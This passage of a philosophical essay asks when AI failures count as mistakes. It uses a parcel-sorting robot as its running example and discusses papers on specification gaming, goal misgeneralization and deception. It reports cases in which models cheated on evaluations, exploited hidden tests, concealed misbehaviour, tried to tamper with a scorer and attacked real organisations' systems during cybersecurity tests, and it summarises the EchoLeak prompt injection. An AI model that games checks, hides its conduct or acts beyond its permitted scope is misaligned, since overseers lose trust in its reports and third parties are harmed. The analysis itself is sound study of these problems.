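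Misspecification also covers situations that differ from those in training, which designers often fail to consider. The word "mistake" fits less well here. Kenton and colleagues say that for most non-trivial tasks it is hard to define and measure what people want, so designers use a proxy, an imperfect substitute that is easier to measure. Even an engineer who does this after careful thought leaves a gap between the ideal and the design. That gap is a failure of the specification, but it is the engineer's mistake only if someone in her position could reasonably have closed it, or at least noticed it.

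### Three hundred points for an empty table

Suppose the sorting robot can work in two ways. If it sorts carefully, it moves 60 parcels an hour, all into the right chutes. If it sweeps its arm across the table, it clears 300 parcels an hour onto the floor.

| Policy | Stated reward per hour | Value to the owner per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Careful sorting | 60 | 60 |
| Pushing | 300 | 0 |

The careful robot is faultless by the owner's standard, and the pushing robot delivers nothing. But the careful robot fails by the stated reward, because it earns 240 fewer points than it could have. Training uses only the points, so if the careful robot happens to try a few sweeps of the arm, training will make sweeping more likely, just as it would correct a clumsy grip. An engineer who looked only at the scores would conclude that the careful robot needed more training.

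*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of around 60 examples like this. In one, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking the blocks was fairly difficult, so the agent turned the red block upside down, which put its bottom face on top.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that the flipped block is a good sign for researchers who only want to test an algorithm, because the agent has found a new way to achieve the objective it was given. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, similarly surprised human experts with its pivotal 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to separate such brilliant solutions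 from undesirable ones. People judge the two results differently because they wanted AlphaGo to win but did not want an upside-down block.

Specification gaming is an odd sort of mistake. We usually expect a more competent agent to make fewer mistakes, but a very good learning algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss. A sorting robot that never discovers the loophole at the edge of the table keeps sorting, which suits its owner better.

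Animals and people can also exploit a badly chosen reward. Rudner and Toner mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing litter to its handler. It began storing litter in a corner and tearing off small pieces to hand over one at a time. Few people would say that the dolphin made a mistake; if anyone did, it was the people who rewarded it for each piece. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who copies homework answers from a classmate to get a good mark. In that case we do blame the student, even though the teacher's marking left the loophole, because the student knows what homework is for. The sorting robot looks much more like the dolphin than like the student.

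### How rarely a proxy is safe

In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a mathematical definition of a reward that a system can exploit. Let *S*(π) be the stated reward that a policy π earns on average, and let *V*(π) be its value by the true standard, in this case the owner's. The stated reward is hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

*S*(π′) > *S*(π) and *V*(π′) < *V*(π).

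The definition is met if some change of policy raises the score and makes the result worse, even if training never leads to that change. Going from careful sorting to pushing is such a change, since it raises the score from 60 to 300 and lowers the value from 60 to 0.

Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackable proxies are very rare if a system can choose among all policies, including those that pick actions at random. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true standard does, or if either the proxy or the true standard gives every policy the same score.

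The result is surprising because some imperfect proxies look harmless. Suppose the depot installs scanners in the chutes and gives the robot a point for each correct delivery, up to 30 points an hour. The robot can stand idle, sort at a steady pace or sort at full speed.

| Policy | Points per hour | Correct deliveries per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Steady pace | 30 | 30 |
| Full speed | 30 | 60 |

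If these are the only three policies, no change from one to another raises the points while lowering the deliveries. The proxy is imperfect, since it gives 30 and 60 deliveries the same points, but it is not hackable. It becomes hackable if the robot can also choose at random at the start of each hour, so that it works at full speed in 60 per cent of the hours and stands idle in the rest. This policy averages 36 deliveries and 18 points. Switching from it to a steady pace raises the points from 18 to 30 but lowers the deliveries from 36 to 30.

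The general reason is that a random mixture of policies earns the weighted average of what those policies earn. We can draw all the mixtures of the three policies as a triangle, with a pure policy at each corner. Mixtures that earn the same number of points lie on a straight line, and so do mixtures that make the same number of deliveries. Unless the two sets of lines are parallel, we can move from any mixture inside the triangle in a direction that raises points and lowers deliveries. If they are parallel, this is impossible only when points and deliveries increase in the same direction. A slightly inaccurate proxy tilts the lines only slightly, but that is enough for points to rise while deliveries fall.

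If nearly every proxy is hackable, then counting every gap between ideal and design as a designer's mistake would mean that nearly every designer has made one. It would be more reasonable to judge designers by what they did about the gap. For example, the engineers at the depot could have put a rim around the table, which would have removed pushing from the available policies, or watched the robot for an hour before they installed it. The theorem also applies regardless of the size of the loss. A drop from 36 deliveries to 30 and a drop from 60 to none both make a reward hackable, but only overlooking the second would be a serious mistake.

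### A correct reward and a wrong goal

A system can also competently pursue the wrong goal because its abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not carry over as its designers wanted. DeepMind (2022) calls this goal misgeneralization. Unlike specification gaming, it can happen even if the designers trained the system with a correct specification.

In DeepMind's example, an agent in a simulated world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert visited the spheres in that order, and the agent earned reward by following it. Researchers then replaced the expert with another agent that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The trained agent followed this one too, and kept doing so even as it lost reward.

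Something similar could happen in the depot. Suppose the engineers fix their reward function, so the robot gets a point only when a scanner confirms the parcel is in the right chute. But throughout training, a lamp lights up above the right chute, and the robot learns to take parcels to the lit chute. Later, an electrician rewires the lamps to show which chutes are full. The robot now carries each parcel skilfully to a full chute and earns hardly any points.

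| | Flipped Lego block | Spheres in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | Rewarded the wrong thing | Rewarded the right thing, but in training "follow the expert" earned reward too |
| Training process | Did its job, which was to raise the score | Did its job, but the reward did not separate the two goals |
| System | Succeeded by the stated reward and failed by the intended purpose | Failed by both |

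In the Lego case, only the designers could plausibly have made a mistake. The spheres are a better case for saying that the system erred, because it fell short of the objective its designers had given it. But nothing in its training had favoured visiting the spheres in the right order over following the expert. It generalised from a poor sample, as the English children do in Turing's example.

Whether the designers also made a mistake depends partly on what "specification" covers. DeepMind seems to mean mainly the reward when it calls a specification correct. Kenton and colleagues include the training environment and the behaviour that designers want in unfamiliar situations, so the lamps in the depot would be a misspecification by their definition. If training data count as part of the specification, as they have so far for the sorting robot, the engineers gave an ambiguous specification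 that included a correct reward function. How much blame they deserve for the ambiguity depends on whether they had any reason to expect someone to rewire the lamps.

### When is a false report an error?

Kenton and colleagues also use the objective to separate errors from deception. Roughly, they say that a system deceives a person if the person takes its signal to mean that something is true when it is not, and responds accordingly in a way that benefits the system. They suggest measuring the benefit by the system's objective, as higher reward or lower loss. A false signal that does not benefit the system is an error.

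Suppose the robot reports "delivered to chute 12" when the parcel is lying on the floor. This report is deception if a clerk awards a point for every reported delivery, but it is only an error if the points come from the scanners, since the robot then gets no point for it. The robot may have produced the report in the same way in both depots. Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception does not require an intent to deceive, because they think it is difficult to tell whether AI systems have intentions.

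Distinguishing deception from error is useful because designers can control what benefits the system, while errors have many causes, including chance, and designers may never eliminate them all. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, but learned to hover between the object and the camera so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. More practice at grasping would not fix this, but a second camera might. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, this was deception, not error. Designers can use this classification to decide what to repair, but it is not a reason to blame the robot hand, since they created the benefit by rewarding whatever looked like a grasp.

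### Taking the reward literally

So far, the robot has treated its stated reward as an order. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an alternative called inverse reward design. Rudner and Toner explain that a system using this approach treats its stated objective as one piece of evidence about what is good.

Suppose the sorting robot is considering whether the owner wants each parcel in the right chute or only wants the table clear. In the engineers' recordings of human sorters, these two outcomes nearly always occurred together. The engineers might have written the same rule for either purpose, so the robot can learn little from the rule about which purpose is correct.

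If the robot gives each purpose a probability of one half, it can work out the expected value of its two policies.

- Pushing: ½ × 300 + ½ × 0 = 150
- Careful sorting: ½ × 60 + ½ × 60 = 60

Careful sorting is worth 60 under either purpose, because it also clears 60 parcels from the table. Pushing the parcels onto the floor has a higher expected value whenever the probability of the second purpose is above 20 per cent, since 0.2 × 300 = 60. So the robot would still push them, even though it doubts that the owner wants this.

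But the robot can also use the photographs of labels from its training as evidence. Suppose 99 in 100 engineers would supply such photographs if the owner cared about the chutes, but only 1 in 100 would if he just wanted a clear table. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities in light of evidence, the odds are now 99 to 1 that the owner cares about the chutes. The expected value of pushing falls to 0.01 × 300 = 3, so the robot sorts the parcels.

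Rudner and Toner report that inverse reward design has made systems more risk-averse and more likely to seek correction, because a system that is uncertain about its objective does not act confidently in unfamiliar situations. They add that existing methods for avoiding misspecification are difficult or costly to use and guarantee nothing. The calculation above illustrates one difficulty, since uncertainty alone did not stop the robot from pushing. The robot also needed either the photographs or an extra rule to be careful.

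The method also changes whose mistake the result is. A robot that infers the owner's purpose from evidence makes an error of inference if it becomes certain that he wants an empty table when the evidence does not support that conclusion. The engineers may also have made a mistake when they wrote the scoring rule, but the robot's inference would still be wrong.

An ordinary robot that only raises its score can't make this mistake, because it doesn't infer what anybody wants. The engineers of a robot that makes such inferences still choose its starting probabilities. If they had set the probability that the owner wanted an empty table to 1, no photograph could have changed it, and the fault would again be theirs.

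### Mistakes of intention and instrumental mistakes

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, divide the mistakes an artificial moral agent could make into two categories. An instrumental mistake concerns facts, and occurs when the agent has a false belief or misjudges the consequences of an action. A mistake of intention concerns what the agent ought to do, and occurs when it has the wrong goal or oversteps a limit. For example, an agent that must make as much of something as possible from a fixed weight of material might keep to the weight but use the wrong kind of material.

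By this division, the misread 7 (case 2) is an instrumental mistake, and pushing parcels onto the floor is a mistake of intention. Badea and Artus explicitly count specification gaming as a kind of mistake of intention, so they blame the agent for the same behaviour that Kenton and colleagues blame on the designer.

Their argument starts from what they call the Interpretation Problem, the claim that people can interpret any rule in an unlimited number of ways, including some that the people who wrote it would reject. They take this from Wittgenstein, whose remarks on rules also led to Kripke's argument about plus and quus. If they are right, engineers cannot solve the problem by adding more rules, because the new rules need interpreting too.

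Badea and Artus illustrate this with the flying wedge, a tactic from the early days of American football. The whole team linked arms in a V in front of the player with the ball and charged down the field. No rule forbade this, and it was very effective, but it made the game dangerous and dull, so the authorities outlawed it. People judged the tactic by values such as artistry and skill, which the rules did not mention. They had perhaps not noticed some of these values until the wedge threatened them. Badea and Artus conclude that designers should build values into a machine's reasoning, for instance by giving it the goal of being trusted by its trainers.

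However, it is hard to see why the machine's behaviour should count as a mistake before the designers have done this. Badea and Artus themselves say that the machine's unwelcome interpretations are "not incorrect". The football players had not made a mistake either. They had found a good way to win, and the authorities changed the rules. An agent can apparently make a mistake of intention only if some obligation already applied to it. If the engineers had built in a value such as "keep the parcels undamaged", and the robot swept them onto the floor anyway, it would make sense to call that a mistake of intention. Without such a value, the term only means that the owner didn't want the result.

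The two categories also overlap in practice. We can say that the robot that follows the lamps wants to use the lit chute, which would be a mistake of intention. Or we can say that it wants to use the right chute and falsely believes that the lamp marks it, which would be an instrumental mistake. Both descriptions predict the same movements, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot settle which of two such descriptions is right. If the robot can still adapt, its response to correction is useful evidence. If it starts to use the labels after the scanner signals a mismatch, a false belief is the better explanation. If it keeps following the lamps however often the scanner signals a mismatch, it is more natural to say that it has the wrong goal.

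### One evaluation, three results

The choice of standard can make a large difference to real measurements. In June 2026 the research nonprofit METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

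METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

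| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Well beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts, for instance, left no data for several informative long tasks. But the model's behaviour is the same in every row, and counting cheating as a success rather than a failure raises the estimate more than twentyfold.

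METR's standard method is a sensible way to find out what work a model can do, because a model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the work. Someone who wanted to know how well the model finds weaknesses in tests could reasonably count some of the same runs as successes, much as Krakovna and colleagues regard the flipped block as a good sign about the algorithm.

METR's definition of cheating also covers two situations that differ in who made the mistake. When a model exploits an unforeseen bug, the designers of the test left a gap, as with the Lego block. An exam that gives no credit for "I don't know" leaves a similar gap, because it rewards guessing. But when the task disallows a strategy and the model uses it anyway, the model has violated the specification, at least if the instructions are part of it. Perhaps its training had rewarded passing tests by any means, in which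 case the reward and the instructions conflicted and the model followed the reward. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task can influence how often models cheat, so the people who write the tests may share some responsibility.

METR noted, from its own observations and from incidents that OpenAI shared, that the model also tended to conceal misbehaviour. This makes the model look less like the dolphin and more like the student. Some safety researchers would then not call the behaviour a mistake, because they use that word only for systems that did not know they were causing harm. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

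In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. This finding should be treated with some caution because, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the evidence. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

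Krakovna and colleagues had described the general danger six years earlier and called it reward tampering. The rule that scores a system always exists somewhere, as a program on a computer or as preferences in a person's head. A system that acts in the world may therefore be able to affect the rule, though designers usually assume it can't. The sorting robot might discover that it can earn points by leaning on the scale under its table. If it did, we couldn't use even the stated reward to judge whether it had succeeded, because the points would no longer count parcels of any kind.

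The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to look for root causes by asking whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged unexpectedly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. The answers would also help to decide who made the mistake. If training had rewarded agents for fooling a scorer, the agents were doing what their developer had reinforced, like the robot that pushes parcels onto the floor. If training had rewarded only honest solutions and the agents attacked the scorer anyway, the case would be closer to goal misgeneralization, and it would be much harder to attribute the whole mistake to the people who set the objective.

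## Does it matter whether the system knew better?

It also seems to matter whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were doing something unwanted, regardless of who set their objective. We often draw this distinction when we judge people. A sorter who sends a parcel down the wrong chute because she misread the label has made a mistake, but one who does it to annoy her employer hasn't, even though the parcel ends up in the same place.

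Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) apply a similar distinction to AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches very skilled people at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They call a harmful output a mistake if the system did not know that the output would lead to harm the developer did not intend, and misaligned if the system did know. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. If a system gives its overseers a convincing answer that it knows to be false, that output is misaligned.

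The category of mistakes also excludes harm the user asked for, which is misuse, and harm that built up slowly through the interaction of many people and systems, which is a structural risk.

Shah and colleagues group risks this way because different risks need different safeguards. When a system causes harm out of ignorance, it helps to give the system more information, make it more capable, or have another program check its actions first. More information may not help if the system already knows that its action is harmful, so Shah and colleagues would then treat it as a possible adversary. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, and they leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper. They needed their definition mainly to set mistakes aside, so it is a little unfair to judge it as a full account of what a mistake is, but it is the clearest statement of a view that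 many people would find natural.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic reasons

The definition depends on what it means for a system to know something. Shah and colleagues answer this by dividing the reasons for a harmful output into two kinds.

An **intrinsic reason** is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so the factor must be present in the system or its training process. The system need not be able to put the factor into words. It is enough if researchers could train a probe, a small program that predicts the factor from the numbers the network computes. An output is misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse.

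An **extrinsic reason** lies in the system's surroundings. Suppose an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the system. The harm depends on a fact the system did not have, so the joke is a mistake. If the user had mentioned the funeral and the system had made the joke anyway, this excuse would not apply.

Intrinsic reasons can come from incorrect inputs to training, such as a bad reward function, or from flawed beliefs and goals that arise in some other way. Shah and colleagues illustrate both with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one experiment, a model's assessment of an argument agreed with the user's stated opinion of it 80 per cent of the time. Human raters may have preferred answers that matched their own views, which would be an incorrect input. Or part of the model may infer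 what the user thinks and adjust the assessment to fit. These explanations could both be true, and Shah and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate them.

By this test, the sorting robot that pushes parcels onto the floor (case 3) is misaligned. It pushes them because of the scoring rule used in its training, and the owner would not endorse that reason. But it is odd to say that the robot knowingly acts against anyone's wishes, since it may contain no information about the owner.

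Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they use "know" very broadly, and compare this to counting a person's unconscious biases as part of what that person knows. Their sense even covers a share-trading system that "honestly believes" its insider trading is legitimate because training rewarded it for making money and penalised it only when it was caught. We would normally say that a human trader who sincerely believed this did not know he was doing wrong, though we might add that he should have.

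They have a practical reason for using the word so broadly. If the reason for a harmful output is in the model, people can in principle find it by examining the model, without knowing where the model will be used. Overseers who knew everything the system knew, and who always judged correctly whether to endorse its outputs, could rule out misalignment but not mistakes. For example, a system might design a new chemical compound with destructive properties that neither it nor its overseers foresaw.

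### Glue on a pizza

Shah and colleagues' present-day example of a mistake is a system that fails to recognise sarcasm and presents it as serious advice, such as adding glue to a pizza so that the cheese sticks. This is less like the funeral than it first appears, because the user's surroundings did not matter. Glue is a bad topping everywhere, and the system presumably had the sarcastic text. It misread that text, perhaps because its training data had too few jokes or because training rewarded it for repeating whatever it found. Either could count as an incorrect input to training, and therefore as an intrinsic reason, which would make the advice misaligned by Shah and colleagues' own definition.

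Shah and colleagues could reply that an intrinsic reason has to be something the system could predict. If nothing inside the system distinguishes the joke from sincere advice, it can't predict that people who follow the advice will be eating glue because of a joke. They say elsewhere that mistakes happen because a system lacks capabilities or information, and failing to understand sarcasm is a lack of capability.

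This reply can be tested. Researchers could collect sarcastic and sincere posts, record the model's internal activity as it reads them, and train a probe on that activity to distinguish the two. If the probe does no better than chance on new posts, the glue advice was probably a mistake. If it does well, the case for misalignment is stronger, because the model had in some sense detected the sarcasm but still passed on the advice. The probe would have to be simple, because a powerful one could learn to recognise sarcasm even if the model hadn't. Even a simple probe would show only that the model contains the information, which it might not use.

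The reply also requires a narrower reading of the definition, as the misread 7 (case 2) illustrates. The robot's engineers had too few photographs of 7s with short top strokes. This gap is a fact about the training process, but the robot can't use it to predict which labels it will misread. If every gap in the training data counted as an intrinsic reason, nearly all errors by learning systems would be misalignment, and only cases of missing information would be mistakes. It is better to count only what the system could detect. The misread 7 is then a mistake, provided the label reader can't tell this 7 from a 1.

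A system can therefore become misaligned by becoming more capable. Suppose a new version of the pizza adviser recognises sarcasm but still recommends the glue, because its training rewarded popular answers. The advice is the same as before, but a failure to recognise sarcasm no longer excuses it.

A more direct way to test whether ignorance explains an output is to supply the missing information. One could add a note to the sarcastic post saying that it is a joke, then ask for the recipe again. If the new recipe leaves out the glue, the system probably recommended it the first time because it had missed the joke.

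### Bias, rewired lamps and harmless errors

Some loan-assessment systems have rejected a disproportionate number of applicants from minority groups. Shah and colleagues classify this as misalignment because part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's group. But the developers may not have intended the bias, and we need not suppose that the system intended anything. If a loan officer had the same bias without noticing it, we might well call her rejections mistakes once somebody pointed out the bias.

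Grouping bias with deception makes more sense as advice about how to repair a system. More information about each applicant would not remove the bias and might give the model new clues to the applicant's group. Engineers have to look for the cause in the model and its training, as they would with a system that deceives its users. That is a good reason for the grouping, but not for saying that the system acted knowingly.

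The robot that carries parcels to whichever chute is lit is another difficult case, because its failure appears to be both a mistake and misalignment. Nobody tells the robot when the electrician rewires the lamps, which looks like an extrinsic reason for the failure. But the robot has also learned to follow lamps instead of labels, and Shah and colleagues treat such goal misgeneralization as a source of misalignment, alongside specification gaming. They would probably accept the overlap, because they say that their areas of risk are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. The overlap does little harm if the aim is to choose safeguards, since the depot can both tell the robot about the lamps and retrain it to read labels. It is a more serious problem for someone who wants to know whether "mistake" is the right word.

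The definition also covers only harmful outputs. A chess program that gives away its queen in a practice game harms nobody, and neither does a robot that misdirects a parcel if a worker catches the error in time. But whether the misread 7 counts as a mistake shouldn't depend on whether the worker notices. Shah and colleagues were writing about severe harm, so they had no reason to discuss such cases, and their definition could say "unwanted" instead of "harmful" without losing its main idea.

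The developer's intentions would still determine which results are unwanted. Whether the system knew better only divides those results into two groups. Someone who thinks that machines can only fall short of our purposes could therefore accept the whole definition and say that machines sometimes do this knowingly and sometimes unknowingly.

### Errors without mental states

Accident investigators often can't tell what a system knew. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a way to describe errors without settling that question. It adapts methods that aviation and other industries use to trace an accident through a chain of causes. For an AI agent, the chain includes system factors, such as poor training data, and contextual factors, such as an unclear task or a broken tool. The causes closest to the incident are cognitive errors, flaws in how the agent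 functions that cause it to fail at the intended task.

Ezell and colleagues sort cognitive errors by four functions, which they illustrate with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a web application.

- **Observation:** it overlooks a component that already exists and plans to build a duplicate.
- **Understanding:** it misunderstands what a subscription involves, so it doesn't realise that it needs to write code for repeat billing.
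- **Decision-making:** it builds its own form for card details, although a safer ready-made one is available.
- **Action execution:** it leaves out the code that should handle errors.

Cognitive errors are observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues stress that the labels do not imply a human-like mental state. These errors include performing the wrong task. An agent that manipulates a user into buying a product, instead of finding one that suits the user's needs, has made a cognitive error even if the manipulation works perfectly. The robot that pushes parcels onto the floor has also made a cognitive error.

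Their case study shows how much this leaves open. A security flaw called EchoLeak allowed an attacker to send an email with hidden instructions that made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal confidential data. According to Ezell and colleagues, Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted user's requests, or it may have identified the commands and complied anyway. Both would be cognitive errors. For Shah and colleagues, Copilot's part in the leak would be a mistake in the first case, but it would look like misalignment in the second. (The attacker's part is misuse in both.)

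To find out whether an agent was fooled, investigators would need detailed logs and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Even these might not be enough, because the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action. "Cognitive error" is easier to apply than "mistake" in Shah and colleagues' sense because it depends only on how the agent departed from the intended task, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish an agent that was fooled from one that was not.

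### Austin's donkeys

People can also fail to know what will happen in different ways. *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), by the philosopher J. L. Austin, illustrates this with two stories about donkeys, which The Spectator's *The philosophical puzzles of the British Socrates* retells. In both, your donkey and mine graze in the same field, and I decide to shoot mine because I have taken a dislike to it. In the first story, I shoot the donkey I aimed at, then find that it is yours. In the second, I aim at my donkey, but it moves as I fire, and I hit yours.

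In the first story, I shot your donkey by mistake because I took it for mine. In the second, I knew which donkey was which but shot yours by accident, because something happened between my aim and the result. I didn't mean to kill your donkey in either story, so "by mistake" and "by accident" are both excuses. Austin distinguished an excuse, which denies that the agent was responsible, from a justification, which denies that the action was wrong.

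The line between mistakes and accidents may not hold everywhere. In *Shooting a donkey*, Rudrum (2013) notes that Austin's oppositions are not always tenable. He tests this one on Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, which opens with a fatal accident that leads to a mistake, and finds that the events both challenge and vindicate Austin. But the line is clear enough in the depot. If the robot reads a 7 as a 1, it uses chute 1 by mistake. If it reads the 7 correctly and a passing worker knocks the parcel into chute 1, the parcel gets there by accident.

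Shah and colleagues count both kinds of ignorance as mistakes, and they describe harm like that caused by the unexpectedly destructive compound as an accidental side effect. The table applies all three approaches to four events. Shah and colleagues themselves give only one of its verdicts, that the funeral joke is a mistake.

| Event | Shah and colleagues | Ezell and colleagues | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
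| Joke to someone at a funeral | Mistake | Contextual factor: missing information | By mistake |
| Robot can't tell a 7 from a 1 | Mistake | Error of observation or understanding | By mistake |
| Robot uses the right chute, which broke a minute ago | Mistake | Contextual factor: a faulty tool | By accident |
| Robot pushes parcels onto the floor for points | Misalignment | Error of decision-making | Neither |

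Austin's distinction helps with repair, because a better label reader would prevent the second event but not the third. It also fits ordinary speech better, because few people would say the robot made a mistake by using a chute that had just broken. But the distinction requires an agent that can take one thing for another. A label reader can do this if training has given its inner states the function of indicating digits. Someone who rejects that account could still call the misread 7 a cognitive error.

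When I say I did something by mistake, you can also ask whether I should have looked more carefully. If the donkeys were different colours and I didn't bother to check, I still shot yours by mistake, but you have good reason to be angry. This kind of carelessness is hard to classify if we consider only whether the agent knew.

### Real targets in a simulated exercise

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding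 between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests.

Anthropic said that the models had therefore treated the real systems as part of the exercise. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it said the line between the two is not perfectly sharp. If this account is right, the incidents are an even better example of a mistake than the funeral joke, because Anthropic told these models something false, while the joking system just wasn't told about the funeral.

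The models responded differently when signs emerged that their targets were real.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's system was real, and it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public library. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year 2026.
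- **An internal research model** stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real.

Austin's first story fits most of what the July account describes. The models hit their intended targets but were wrong about what those targets were or whether they belonged to the exercise. One part was closer to the second story, because Mythos 5 published its package to catch the fictional company, but 15 real systems ran it, including one that belonged to a security firm the model did not know existed. When the model went on to use that firm's credentials, it again treated a real system as a fictional one.

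### Evidence that the models could have known

Anthropic revised its verdict in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. After further experiments, it attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

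In one experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run, without context. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described the evidence this way only three times, in about 1 per cent of its actions. So it had the evidence and the ability to interpret it. The misconfigured test was still an extrinsic reason for the harm, but the model's failure to draw the obvious conclusion seems to have been an intrinsic one.

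Anthropic also came close to removing Mythos 5's ignorance by restarting the run just before the model committed itself to publishing the package and adding evidence that the internet was real. In about 88 per cent of these reruns, the model wrote that the target might be real, up from about 11 per cent. But it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of them, much as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. In 22 per cent of the reruns with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

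Ignorance therefore explains part of what Mythos 5 did, since it stopped when it was certain but not when it strongly suspected. But someone who merely suspects that her neighbour's donkey is in her sights should lower the gun. We would call a person who behaved as Mythos 5 did reckless, even if she was telling the truth when she said she hadn't known.

Anthropic also looked inside the model, using a tool that turns a network's internal activity into sentences. Mythos 5's written reasoning referred to a simulated environment at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these the tool's output described the environment as real. This method resembles Shah and colleagues' probe, and the result suggests that the model may have "known" in their expansive sense. The evidence is weak because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the tool can make things up. Anthropic also found no evidence that the model was explicitly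 aware of being misleading in its reasoning. A model could thus "know" by the probe test without being aware of it, and people who ask whether someone knew better are usually asking about awareness.

The verdict differs for each of the other models. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its ignorance about permission explains much of its behaviour. But it had almost never questioned its assumption, which is why Anthropic calls its conduct reckless.

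The internal research model looks best in the July account because it stopped when it recognised that its target was a real company. But when researchers reran the end of its attack, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. When they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, it stopped every time. This suggests that the model would not knowingly have attacked a real company, but that it was lucky to recognise the target as real when it did.

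The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which may be the closest of the four to a plain mistake. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to leave the exercise. When it couldn't, it attacked a third party's machine. When questioned later, it always described the machine as part of the exercise. Anthropic was less concerned about this incident than about the others, but its investigation was only preliminary.

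All these findings come from a company examining its own models, and it relied heavily on other language models to classify the answers its models gave. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says Anthropic has engaged METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks.

The people who ran the tests did not know better either. Both Anthropic and Irregular believed the machines were offline, though they too could have found out otherwise. In July, Anthropic listed precautions that might have revealed the problem sooner, including checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them.

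## Is a failure during learning a mistake?

Anthropic and Irregular could have checked their test machines in advance, but a learner often can't find out whether an action works without trying it. In case 4, the sorting robot is still learning the layout of the depot when it tries a chute that it hasn't used before, and the chute turns out to be the wrong one. Saying that a learner's failures are "expected" can mean two things, and only one of them would excuse the robot.

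### Predictable failures and acceptable failures

We may expect a failure because past failure rates predict it. If the robot has sent about 50 of every 1,000 parcels down the wrong chute for months, its owner can expect about 50 of the next 1,000 to go the wrong way. But even when a failure is predictable, the robot or its engineers might have been able to do better. If a dirty lens causes 40 of those 50 failures, cleaning it would easily prevent them.

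We may also expect a failure in the sense that a good learner should risk it, because the information is worth the possible loss. Such a failure can be unlikely. Suppose the robot has good evidence that a new chute has a 90% chance of being right, but it tries the chute and finds that it's wrong. Nobody would have predicted this failure, but the attempt was still sensible.

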